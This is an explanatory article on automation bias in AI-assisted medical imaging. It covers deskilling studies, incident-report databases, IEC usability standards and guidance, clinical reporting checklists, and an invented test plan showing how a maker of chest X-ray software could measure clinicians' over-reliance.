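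The study also shows that a hospital can easily lose the evidence it would need for an audit. The platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers did not extract one organisation's data in time. They still had the readers' decisions but could no longer analyse that organisation's images and AI outputs for signs of change. If a doctor discovers in June that the X-ray software missed a collapsed lung in March, the hospital can investigate how the miss happened only if it still has the March output and the decision that followed.

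Some hospitals and companies already monitor AI in routine use. Luis and colleagues describe programmes at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs, but only their account of the Unilabs programme mentions how readers interact with the AI. They also cite LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of AI on more than 90,000 chest X-rays in the National Health Service. It mainly tested whether using AI to prioritise X-rays improved the patient's route to diagnosis, not whether readers caught the AI's mistakes.

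### What a 98 per cent agreement rate can mean

Suppose three hospitals each use the X-ray software on 1,000 patients, and the doctors at each hospital agree with it on 980 of them. In the table, we assume that a doctor who rejects a wrong output makes the right diagnosis.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Agreement | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
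| Hospital A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Hospital B | 70 | 50 | 0 | 98% | 50 |
| Hospital C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 98% | 40 |

Three hospitals have identical logs. In Hospital A, the software is accurate and the doctors catch all of its mistakes. In Hospital B, the software is less accurate, perhaps because the hospital uses an older X-ray machine, and the doctors catch only 20 of its 70 mistakes. In Hospital C, the software is as accurate as in Hospital A, but the doctors barely look at the images, and the few outputs they reject happen to be correct.

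To distinguish the hospitals, someone has to establish the correct diagnosis without relying on the software or the doctor who used it, for example by having a radiologist read the image without seeing the output, or by checking a later CT scan. A radiologist who sees the same outline might make the same mistake. CT scans are more reliable, but doctors order them mainly for patients they are already worried about, so a sample of scanned patients would contain few whom a doctor wrongly reassured and sent home.

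Every wrong output that a doctor accepted is among the 980 agreements, so a hospital that reviewed only the 20 disagreements, which are easier to find, would miss them all. If a radiologist re-read 100 of the agreements at random, she would expect to find about five errors in Hospital B and two in Hospital C, where she would have about an 11 per cent chance of finding none. Some of the errors she found would be ones the doctors would have made without the software.

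*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a reader study from Singapore, shows that clinicians who agree with an AI at similar rates can differ in how often they are right when they disagree with it. Consultants agreed with the AI in 84.1 per cent of readings and junior residents in 81.4 per cent. The researchers knew which patients had cancer, so they could work out who was right in each disagreement. The AI was right in 55 per cent of its disagreements with consultants and 67 per cent of those with junior residents.

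### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most widely discussed field study examined what doctors do during colonoscopies when the AI is off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the large bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so a common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

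*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from days without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

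The share of examinations in which clinicians found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination.

The study was not randomised across the two periods, so something else may have caused the fall. The most plausible alternative is a heavier workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 eligible examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The fall was also largest in the centres that started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues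 say this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the result would be evidence of deskilling rather than direct evidence of automation bias. With the AI off, a doctor has no output to accept and cannot take the absence of a mark to mean that the bowel is clear. To measure automation bias, the researchers would have needed to know which adenomas the AI failed to mark, and whether doctors missed those more often with the AI than without it.

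The two problems may still share a cause. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who over-rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That describes reduced effort more than lost ability, and a doctor could reverse a drop in effort the next day. The researchers did not have data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to separate the two explanations.

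Other papers distinguish deskilling from automation bias differently. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial, describes deskilling as a possible result of over-reliance, "referred to as automation bias". *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* treats automation bias as one of three mechanisms behind deskilling. A manufacturer has good reason to distinguish the two because they require different tests. The X-ray company would look for deskilling by turning its software off, and for automation bias by leaving it on and examining what doctors do when the software is wrong.

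A later trial in Norway found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Examinations with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
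|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. Some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

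The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once people stop using the AI. The studies also measured different outcomes. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so doctors may mainly have missed smaller growths, some of which the Norwegian measure excludes. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Over three years, however, doctors may improve for other reasons, which could hide any harm from using AI.

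The Polish results also complicate comparisons with unaided doctors. Before AI arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 25.3 per cent of examinations on days with AI and 22.4 per cent on AI-free days in the same months. The rate with AI was therefore higher than the later unaided rate but lower than the earlier one, though the gap between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could be due to chance. If doctors' unaided performance declines after they start using the X-ray software, a baseline measured later will make the software look better than it is.

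### Over-reliance in incident reports

The FDA's database of device incidents, called MAUDE, could contain evidence of over-reliance in actual use. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. Reportable events can involve user error, so a manufacturer should in principle report a serious injury that occurred because a doctor accepted a false outline.

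In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of the reports. Neither product helps a doctor interpret an image. Reporters classified 91 per cent of the events as malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths, compared with 77 per cent for devices without AI.

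The database doesn't track errors by analysts and technicians, or how human factors interact with the AI. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 610 did not state whether the reporter was a health professional.

In one report, a patient had a negative result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, a product that assesses blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. The company traced the mistake to one of its analysts rather than to the software, and the database lists the event as an injury. That category does not record whether the patient's doctors discounted other signs of disease because of the negative result, which an investigator would need to know to identify over-reliance.

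The written descriptions can include details that the categories omit. Babic and colleagues found user mistakes in several reports classified as malfunctions, and they cite an earlier analysis in which Correia and colleagues concluded that user errors and the way people apply AI devices are particularly likely to cause harm. Finding such mistakes requires reading the descriptions, but researchers who work with large numbers of reports usually rely on codes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 broad categories of device problem, one of which covers software. A code for a software problem can record that an outline was false, but not that the doctor could have recognised the error.

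The larger problem is that many of the AI errors that clinicians accept are never reported. When the doctor inserts a chest drain in the patient with the fold of skin, the next X-ray shows a fully expanded lung, as it would have without the drain. The treatment appears to have worked, so nobody has reason to question the diagnosis. The patient with the missed pocket of air may recover at home, because small collapses often heal without treatment. If he returns in worse condition, the doctor who sees him then may assume that the lung collapsed after the first visit.

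Even if the hospital discovers the mistake, a report is unlikely unless someone checks what the software displayed and regards the mistake as a device problem. Staff may call it a misdiagnosis and discuss it only within the department. The company may reply that its software misses a known share of collapsed lungs and performed as specified. Babic and colleagues similarly point out that when a device gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and he turns out not to have it, nobody can tell from that one patient whether the device malfunctioned.

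Babic and colleagues compare unreported problems to crimes that are missing from arrest figures because no one was arrested. The database also does not record how many times people used each device, so researchers cannot use it to calculate the rate of problems per use. If the X-ray company received no reports of over-reliance in two years, that would be very weak evidence that doctors are checking the outputs.

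### The argument for studying use outside the laboratory

Wekenborg and colleagues argue in *npj Digital Medicine* that regulation relies too heavily on laboratory findings, which often fail to carry over to hospitals. AI is valuable only if clinicians use it well, they say, and clinicians work under time pressure, interruptions, local rules and tight budgets that a laboratory does not reproduce. They extend this criticism to frameworks such as IEC 62366-1, which they say also neglect long-term adaptation and look at one device at a time instead of all the AI a clinician deals with. They add that standards in preparation draw on the experience of a few developers and small expert groups instead of on studies of actual use.

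The main example is an observational study by Google Health of software that screens for diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand. The software rejected many images as too poor to analyse, although human readers could have assessed them. This gave staff more work and stress, and patients waited longer. A test with good images in a quiet room would probably have missed this problem. But the staff could see it as it happened, whereas a clinician who accepts a wrong output often doesn't notice the error, so observers may not notice it either.

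The criticism of IEC 62366-1 fairly describes where companies usually collect their evidence, but the standard does allow evidence from actual use to overturn the presumption that a product is acceptably safe to use. However, a company that relies on complaints and incident reports for that evidence will rarely hear about over-reliance.

Wekenborg and colleagues propose a set of tools to study clinicians at work. The set includes physiological readings from smartwatches and short questions, during or after use, about stress, workload and trust. Observers or video would record behaviour, and questionnaires would cover each person's experience and attitude to AI. The researchers want tools cheap enough to use with hundreds or thousands of doctors, and suggest that AI could analyse the data. They had not yet tested the full set when they published the proposal.

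These tools could help a company find out when doctors are overloaded or have stopped opening the original image, but they would not show whether an accepted output was correct. Automation bias is harder to measure in a hospital than in a laboratory, because researchers in a laboratory choose images with known diagnoses, while a hospital has to pay someone to establish the diagnosis for each case it wants to check. Wekenborg and colleagues say that performance measures, such as error rates, transfer fairly easily from the laboratory to the clinic, but this is too optimistic for automation bias.

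## Proposals for adding reliance tests to usability engineering

IEC 62366-1 allows the X-ray company to plant a missed collapse in its usability test, but gives no advice on how many errors to plant, whom to compare the doctors with, or what to do with the result. Since 2024, manufacturers, standards committees and university researchers have begun to write guidance for AI devices. Most of it covers which risks a company should consider, with very little on how to measure them.

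### A position paper from industry

The position paper *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024) explores how to apply the existing usability engineering process to AI. It was written by Engler, Johner, Krepcke and two colleagues, who worked at Benkana Interfaces, the Johner Institute, and the manufacturers Siemens Healthcare, Philips Healthcare and Stryker. The paper identifies AI-specific factors that can affect safe use, analyses IEC 62366-1 in light of them, and provides a step-by-step guide to identifying, evaluating and reducing the risks. The abstract refers to use-related risks in general and does not mention automation bias or over-reliance.

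Engler explained some of the reasoning in his 2026 talk, starting from the standard's model of perception, cognition and action. Engineers work hard to make the processing between input and output predictable in an ordinary device, but he says it is no longer predictable in an AI device. He therefore extends the device side of the standard's model to include the training data, the trained model, and the people who design and monitor it. A usability team using this version would have a reason to ask the data scientists, before writing any use scenarios, where the X-ray software tends to fail. For example, if the training images contained few small pockets of air, doctors will probably encounter some that the software has not marked.

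The X-ray software is predictable in the sense that it gives the same answer every time it analyses the same image. Nobody can say in advance which new images it will get wrong, but once it has missed a collapse, the company can show that image to every participant in a test.

Engler thinks the usual methods largely still work for software that presents a result. He adds three questions for the tester: whether users will notice a bias in the model, whether they will notice where its performance is limited, and how they will carry out the oversight the manufacturer expects of them. The second question is closely related to over-reliance, because a doctor who knows the software often misses air at the top of the lung should look there herself. But a company could try to answer all three by interviewing doctors, without showing them a wrong output.

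### IEC's planned guidance on AI

IEC is using the position paper as the basis for a technical specification, IEC TS 62366-3, meant to help manufacturers comply with IEC 62366-1 when a device uses AI. The proposal, BSI's *IEC 62A/1648/NP Medical devices*, describes a document that "contains no requirements" and is not for regulatory purposes, so a manufacturer could ignore it and still comply with IEC 62366-1.

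Guidance of this kind can nevertheless influence reviewers. In the European Union, notified bodies compare a manufacturer's work with the state of the art. Andreas Purde of the notified body TÜV SÜD, whose slides appear in German UPA's *Usability Engineering aus Sicht einer benannten Stelle* (2026), points out that the state of the art is not the same as the best possible method, and that whether a reviewer likes a solution is irrelevant. A reviewer therefore can't insist on planted errors just because he would like to see them. He would have a much better argument if IEC recommended them and manufacturers adopted them.

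The document is still a draft. Voting on the proposal closed on 4 June 2025, according to *IEC/NP TS 62366-3*, an entry from the Albanian standards body DPS. *IEC TS 62366-3 ED1*, an entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, records the approval of a working draft two days later and dates the committee draft 25 September 2026. The German standards institute DIN lists IEC's committee draft with a start date of 3 August 2026. Engler said in August that the working group had finished its first round of revision and that a first public version would follow for comment.

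By Engler's account, the draft contains recommendations on the individual clauses of IEC 62366-1 that so far add little to the standard. It covers only safe use, not effectiveness, efficiency or satisfaction. It also leaves out continuous learning, in which a model keeps changing after sale, although the position paper discussed it. The draft mainly addresses software that presents a result, such as the X-ray program. It covers less fully software that works out an answer in conversation with the user, or that partly controls a physical process, such as a surgical robot. Wekenborg and colleagues had criticised the guidance then in preparation for neglecting tools based on large language models, and judging by Engler's description, that criticism still holds.

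Automation bias appears in Engler's talk only in a list of suggested additions to the document. He wants the document to describe further cognitive biases, "not only confirmation bias", which is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A doctor who suspects a collapsed lung from a patient's sudden chest pain may accept a false outline because it fits her suspicion, while one with no such suspicion may accept it because the software drew it. To separate the two biases, a tester has to vary the patient's story to test for the first and the software's output to test for the second. A company that tested only for confirmation bias could show correct outputs throughout.

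The working group also disagrees about whether its guidance should cover monitoring after sale, as the position paper does. Engler reports that supporters say AI devices need a good deal of usability work at that stage, while opponents say IEC 62366-1 applies only to development. The opponents are right about the standard's scope, but automation bias may grow over months of use, and guidance that ended at the point of sale would leave that period to other documents.

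### The guide in NEJM AI

In *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Rebecca Mathias, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues reviewed usability and safety standards, regulators' guidelines and research on AI in health care, and held discussions with experts. They concluded that existing approval requirements only partly address the risks that arise when people use AI devices. Gilbert, who led the team, was also one of Wekenborg's co-authors.

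The guide identifies seven main risks. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), the university's summary, mentions these:

| Risk | Example with the X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted output | A doctor takes "suspected" to mean "confirmed" |
| Miscalibrated trust | A doctor ignores a correct outline, or relies on every outline |
| Automation bias | A doctor accepts an unmarked image without examining the lung |
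| Deskilling | A doctor reads less well when the software is down |
| Technostress | Frequent false outlines add to the strain of a night shift |
| Indication creep | Staff begin using the software on children, for whom it was not designed |
| System changes and operating modes | An update lowers the threshold for an outline and nobody tells the doctors |

The examples are illustrative, and the second and third risks overlap. But automation bias is a separate item on the list, so a company that worked through the list would have to write something about this bias.

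The recommendations match parts of the usability engineering file. Mathias and colleagues want manufacturers to define who uses the device, in what context, and which tasks fall to the person and which to the software. Under IEC 62366-1, the users and context belong in the use specification, and the division of tasks would shape the hazard-related use scenarios. Advice to make results easy to understand and fit them into the clinical workflow would affect the user interface specification. Training and safe fallback options are risk controls, so the manufacturer would record them as such and test whether they work. Changes would be communicated in the accompanying documents and would usually be a reason to repeat part of the evaluation.

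The guide also recommends that manufacturers systematically monitor over-reliance after sale and correct it where necessary. This is stronger advice than most regulators give, but following it requires a way to recognise over-reliance in a hospital, where a doctor's agreement with the software looks the same whether or not the doctor checked its output. The researchers deliberately kept the recommendations general to suit many products, and TU Dresden's summary describes no test design or pass criterion for automation bias. The team plans to try the recommendations on pilot applications next, so there is no evidence yet that manufacturers who follow them will find more over-reliance than those who don't.

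### Reporting guidelines for clinical studies

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for researchers reporting the first studies of an AI decision support system in live clinical use. It concentrates on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups took part in the consensus process. Baptiste Vasey, the checklist's lead author, also co-wrote the guide in *NEJM AI*.

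*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* examines how closely studies of eye disease follow DECIDE-AI and reproduces its checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten generic ones. Under the checklist, researchers should describe the intended users, how the system fits into the patient's care and what effect it should have. In the abstract, they should consider naming the main safety endpoints and the human factors they evaluated.

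For the X-ray software, such a study might follow doctors in two emergency departments for three months and report how they used the outlines and what went wrong. That could reveal over-reliance in conditions that no usability test reproduces. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting standard, so a researcher can follow it and still report a human factors evaluation that consisted of a satisfaction questionnaire. An early study, like the FDA's clinical feasibility study, may also include too few wrong outputs to reveal over-reliance.

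Two related checklists, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, apply to later trials. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, explains that SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI the published report, including the skills users need, the interaction between clinicians and AI, and an analysis of error cases. The error analysis is the most useful of these for detecting automation bias, because researchers who have to list the cases the software got wrong can readily add what the clinician decided in each. The review argues that studies should document from the outset how clinicians review, override or act on recommendations, rather than waiting until the model's accuracy is established.

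### An illustrative plan for the X-ray software

A company that wanted to use these proposals could combine them as follows. All the numbers are invented.

The plan begins with a use scenario. A young man arrives at night with mild breathlessness, and the software misses a small pocket of air at the top of his left lung. The doctor glances at the unmarked image, records that the lungs are normal and sends him home, where the lung collapses further. The company records the use error as "does not identify a visible collapse on an unmarked image". It also notes that the software is working within its specification, so that nobody can later exclude the scenario by classing it as a device failure. It writes a second scenario for the false outline over a fold of skin. It could look for more scenarios in the hazard examples annexed to ISO's new guidance on machine learning, which CEN (2026) has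 published as a European draft.

In the formative tests, eight emergency doctors each read 20 X-rays with the software. The software missed a collapse in two of the images and drew a false outline on a third. All three are real software errors, and CT scans have established the correct diagnoses. The facilitator tells the doctors, as the manual does, that the software can be wrong, but not how often or where. After the session, an interviewer goes through each wrong diagnosis with the doctor who made it.

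Suppose five of the eight doctors miss at least one unmarked collapse, and three of them say they took the missing mark as an all-clear. The company changes the interface to show an enlarged view of the tops of both lungs beside every image, marked or not. *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, by Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, calls for features of this general kind, which nudge users towards more critical decisions, and for a systematic approach to identifying users' biases and the effects of those biases. The company then tests the new design with eight other doctors and different images.

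The formative stage suits planted errors well because it has no pass mark, so the company doesn't have to explain a failure to a regulator. The summative test should still include a collapse that the software misses, with success defined as the correct diagnosis, to confirm that the enlarged view causes no new misunderstanding.

None of these tests can estimate how much the software raises the rate of missed collapses, so the company runs a separate controlled study. Forty emergency doctors who took no part in the earlier tests read the same 120 images twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with the software. Half of them start with the software. The set contains 40 collapsed lungs that the software marks, 12 collapsed lungs that it misses, eight healthy lungs that it wrongly marks and 60 healthy lungs that it correctly leaves unmarked. Each doctor reads the 12 collapses missed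 by the software both ways, which gives 480 pairs of readings. If doctors overlook the collapse in 192 readings without the software and 240 with it, the rate has risen from 40 to 50 per cent. The analysis has to account for the fact that each doctor reads many images and each image is read by many doctors.

After launch, the company needs to know whether the rate changes. Engler suggests that software makers use logs, which he compares to a flight recorder, and prompt users for feedback during use. He adds that somebody has to develop these features, so the company must plan them before the product is finished. A useful log for the X-ray software would record each output, whether the doctor opened the enlarged view, and her diagnosis.

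The log does not record who was right. Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month, 40 of which show a collapsed lung, and the software misses four. If a radiologist re-reads 200 of the unmarked images at random without seeing the software's output, she will find fewer than one missed collapse on average. Fifty hospitals doing the same would together find about 20, from 10,000 images. At a minute per image, this takes nearly 170 hours of radiologists' time every month. If the emergency doctors had overlooked ten of those 20, the true rate at which they overlook collapses the software misses could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent.

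The company could look for change more cheaply by inviting some of the hospitals' doctors to repeat the controlled study with new images after six months of using the software. They would know it was a test, but so did the doctors in the first study. If the effect of wrong outputs had grown from 10 to 20 percentage points, the company would have good evidence that experience with the software had made doctors check its outputs less.

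### Cost

The controlled study requires 9,600 readings, or about 160 hours of doctors' time at a minute each, plus the work of recruiting the doctors and confirming the diagnoses. Engler says that meaningful statistics on use errors would require many more interactions than a usability test includes, and that usability testing is too laborious a way to collect those statistics. A study of this size would be out of proportion for a small company with a low-risk product, and IEC 62366-1 allows the effort to vary with the risk.

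The objection is weaker for diagnostic imaging software, because the maker may be running a reader study anyway and would mainly need to add more images that the software got wrong.

Citing published experiments might save the company money, but the experiments on chest X-rays used different software with different errors and displays, and some fields have no experiments to cite. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, states that no comparable experiment has exposed them to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

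Updates are a more serious problem because a new version of the model will miss different collapses, which doctors may find easier or harder to spot. Purde lists failure to re-evaluate after changes among the common faults in manufacturers' files. Repeating the full study for every update is unrealistic, but the company could repeat the small formative test with the new version's errors and keep the large study for changes to the interface or a marked shift in what the software misses.

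### Participants who expect errors

About one output in six is wrong in the controlled study, which may make doctors more suspicious than they would be at work. To check for this, the company can show each doctor the images in a different random order and compare how often doctors overlook the first collapse that the software missed with how often they overlook the last. If they overlook the last one clearly less often, that would suggest they had learned to expect errors, and the rate for the first would be the better guide to ordinary use.

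Knowing that software makes mistakes does not fully protect people from following its wrong advice. The ultrasound review describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. The objection therefore affects how to interpret the results more than whether to do the study. If suspicious doctors still accept wrong outputs, the company has found a real problem, but it learns less if they accept none.

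### How much over-reliance is acceptable

Purde warns manufacturers about the "95% trap". A company decides that 95 per cent of users must respond correctly to an alarm, and the auditor asks whether that is enough, given the risk management file. If the other 5 per cent of responses could kill a patient, the figure may be far too low.

With AI, a fixed pass mark can also be far too high. Doctors working alone find only 60 per cent of the collapsed lungs that the X-ray software misses, so no design would pass a requirement that 95 per cent of doctors find them. The result has to be compared with what doctors do unaided, which can be done in at least two ways. The table shows how many patients out of 1,000 with a collapsed lung have it overlooked by the doctor. It combines the invented figures from the earlier reader study with those from the new one, and assumes that the enlarged view makes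 no difference when the software is right.

| Collapsed lungs overlooked | Doctor alone | First interface | Interface with enlarged view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 that the software marks | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 that the software misses | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 90 |

Even the first interface clearly succeeds when judged by the total, so a company that used this criterion alone would have no reason to improve it. Both interfaces fail when judged by the middle row, because doctors overlook more of these collapses with the software than without it. A rule that allowed no increase in that row would block a product that prevents missed diagnoses in 110 of every 1,000 patients.

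A reasonable company would use both rows. It would require a benefit overall, set a limit in advance on how much worse doctors may do when the software is wrong, and justify that limit in the risk management file by the severity of the harm. It would also have to explain why it could not reduce the remaining ten missed diagnoses. But there is no agreed figure for the limit, and neither Engler nor TU Dresden suggests one. Two companies with identical results could set different limits, so that one passes and the other fails. Usability specialists have not settled simpler questions either, such as how many people to test in each user group. Purde says that fewer than five cannot be right, then asks his audience what the number should be.

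### Usability testing or clinical evaluation

Some of this work looks more like clinical research than usability engineering. In the European Union, manufacturers must already carry out a *clinical evaluation*, an assessment of clinical data to show that the device is safe and performs as intended. The people who do it are used to working with confirmed diagnoses, comparison groups and statistics. Arguably, they should measure over-reliance, and usability testers should only look for faults in the interface.

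The argument is stronger for software based on language models. Engler says that a test with 15 users per group is not very reliable for such products, because each conversation goes differently and repeating the test would give different results. He would like IEC's guidance to include summative methods for these products, such as evaluation as part of the clinical evaluation, larger tests with meaningful statistics, and unobserved tests that rely on logs, questionnaires and screen recordings.

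Engler's example is a program that suggests a diagnosis from a person's symptoms. The tester recruits people who have recently seen a doctor, records their symptoms and the doctor's diagnosis, has them use the program, and compares its answer with the doctor's. This gives an independent measure of whether people and program together reach the right result, though Engler notes that it requires many participants and leaves out people who rightly stayed at home. However, it would be a poor test of over-reliance, because the participants already know what the doctor told them and a wrong answer from the program is unlikely to persuade them.

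His other suggestion is better suited to detecting automation bias. Clinicians diagnose patients with the AI, and an experienced specialist diagnoses the same patients separately. When the diagnoses differ, the investigators look for the cause. Part of the study needs a moderator and an observer, and part can run without them. If the specialist does not see the AI's output, the design combines an independent diagnosis, which usability tests often lack, with an interview, which clinical studies often omit. It still needs some measure of how the clinicians would have done without the AI.

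Leaving automation bias entirely to clinical evaluation would have two drawbacks. A clinical study usually comes late, when the interface is finished and expensive to change. It also tends to report only overall accuracy, which can hide the bias. Usability testers working with eight doctors can find the misleading blank image in the first month and change it.

The X-ray company therefore needs both, but there is a risk that each team will leave the problem to the other. German UPA's slides suggest that this happens with simpler hazards. Purde finds missing links between risk management, usability evaluation, training and clinical evaluation, and finds that scenarios such as alarm handling are left out of the usability test. He also finds use errors from the summative test that nobody fully assessed. The company could reduce this risk by giving the missed collapse a single entry in its risk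 management file and requiring both teams to report against it. If doctors in the clinical study then missed more unmarked collapses with the software than without it, the usability team would have to reopen the scenario and look for the cause in the interface.
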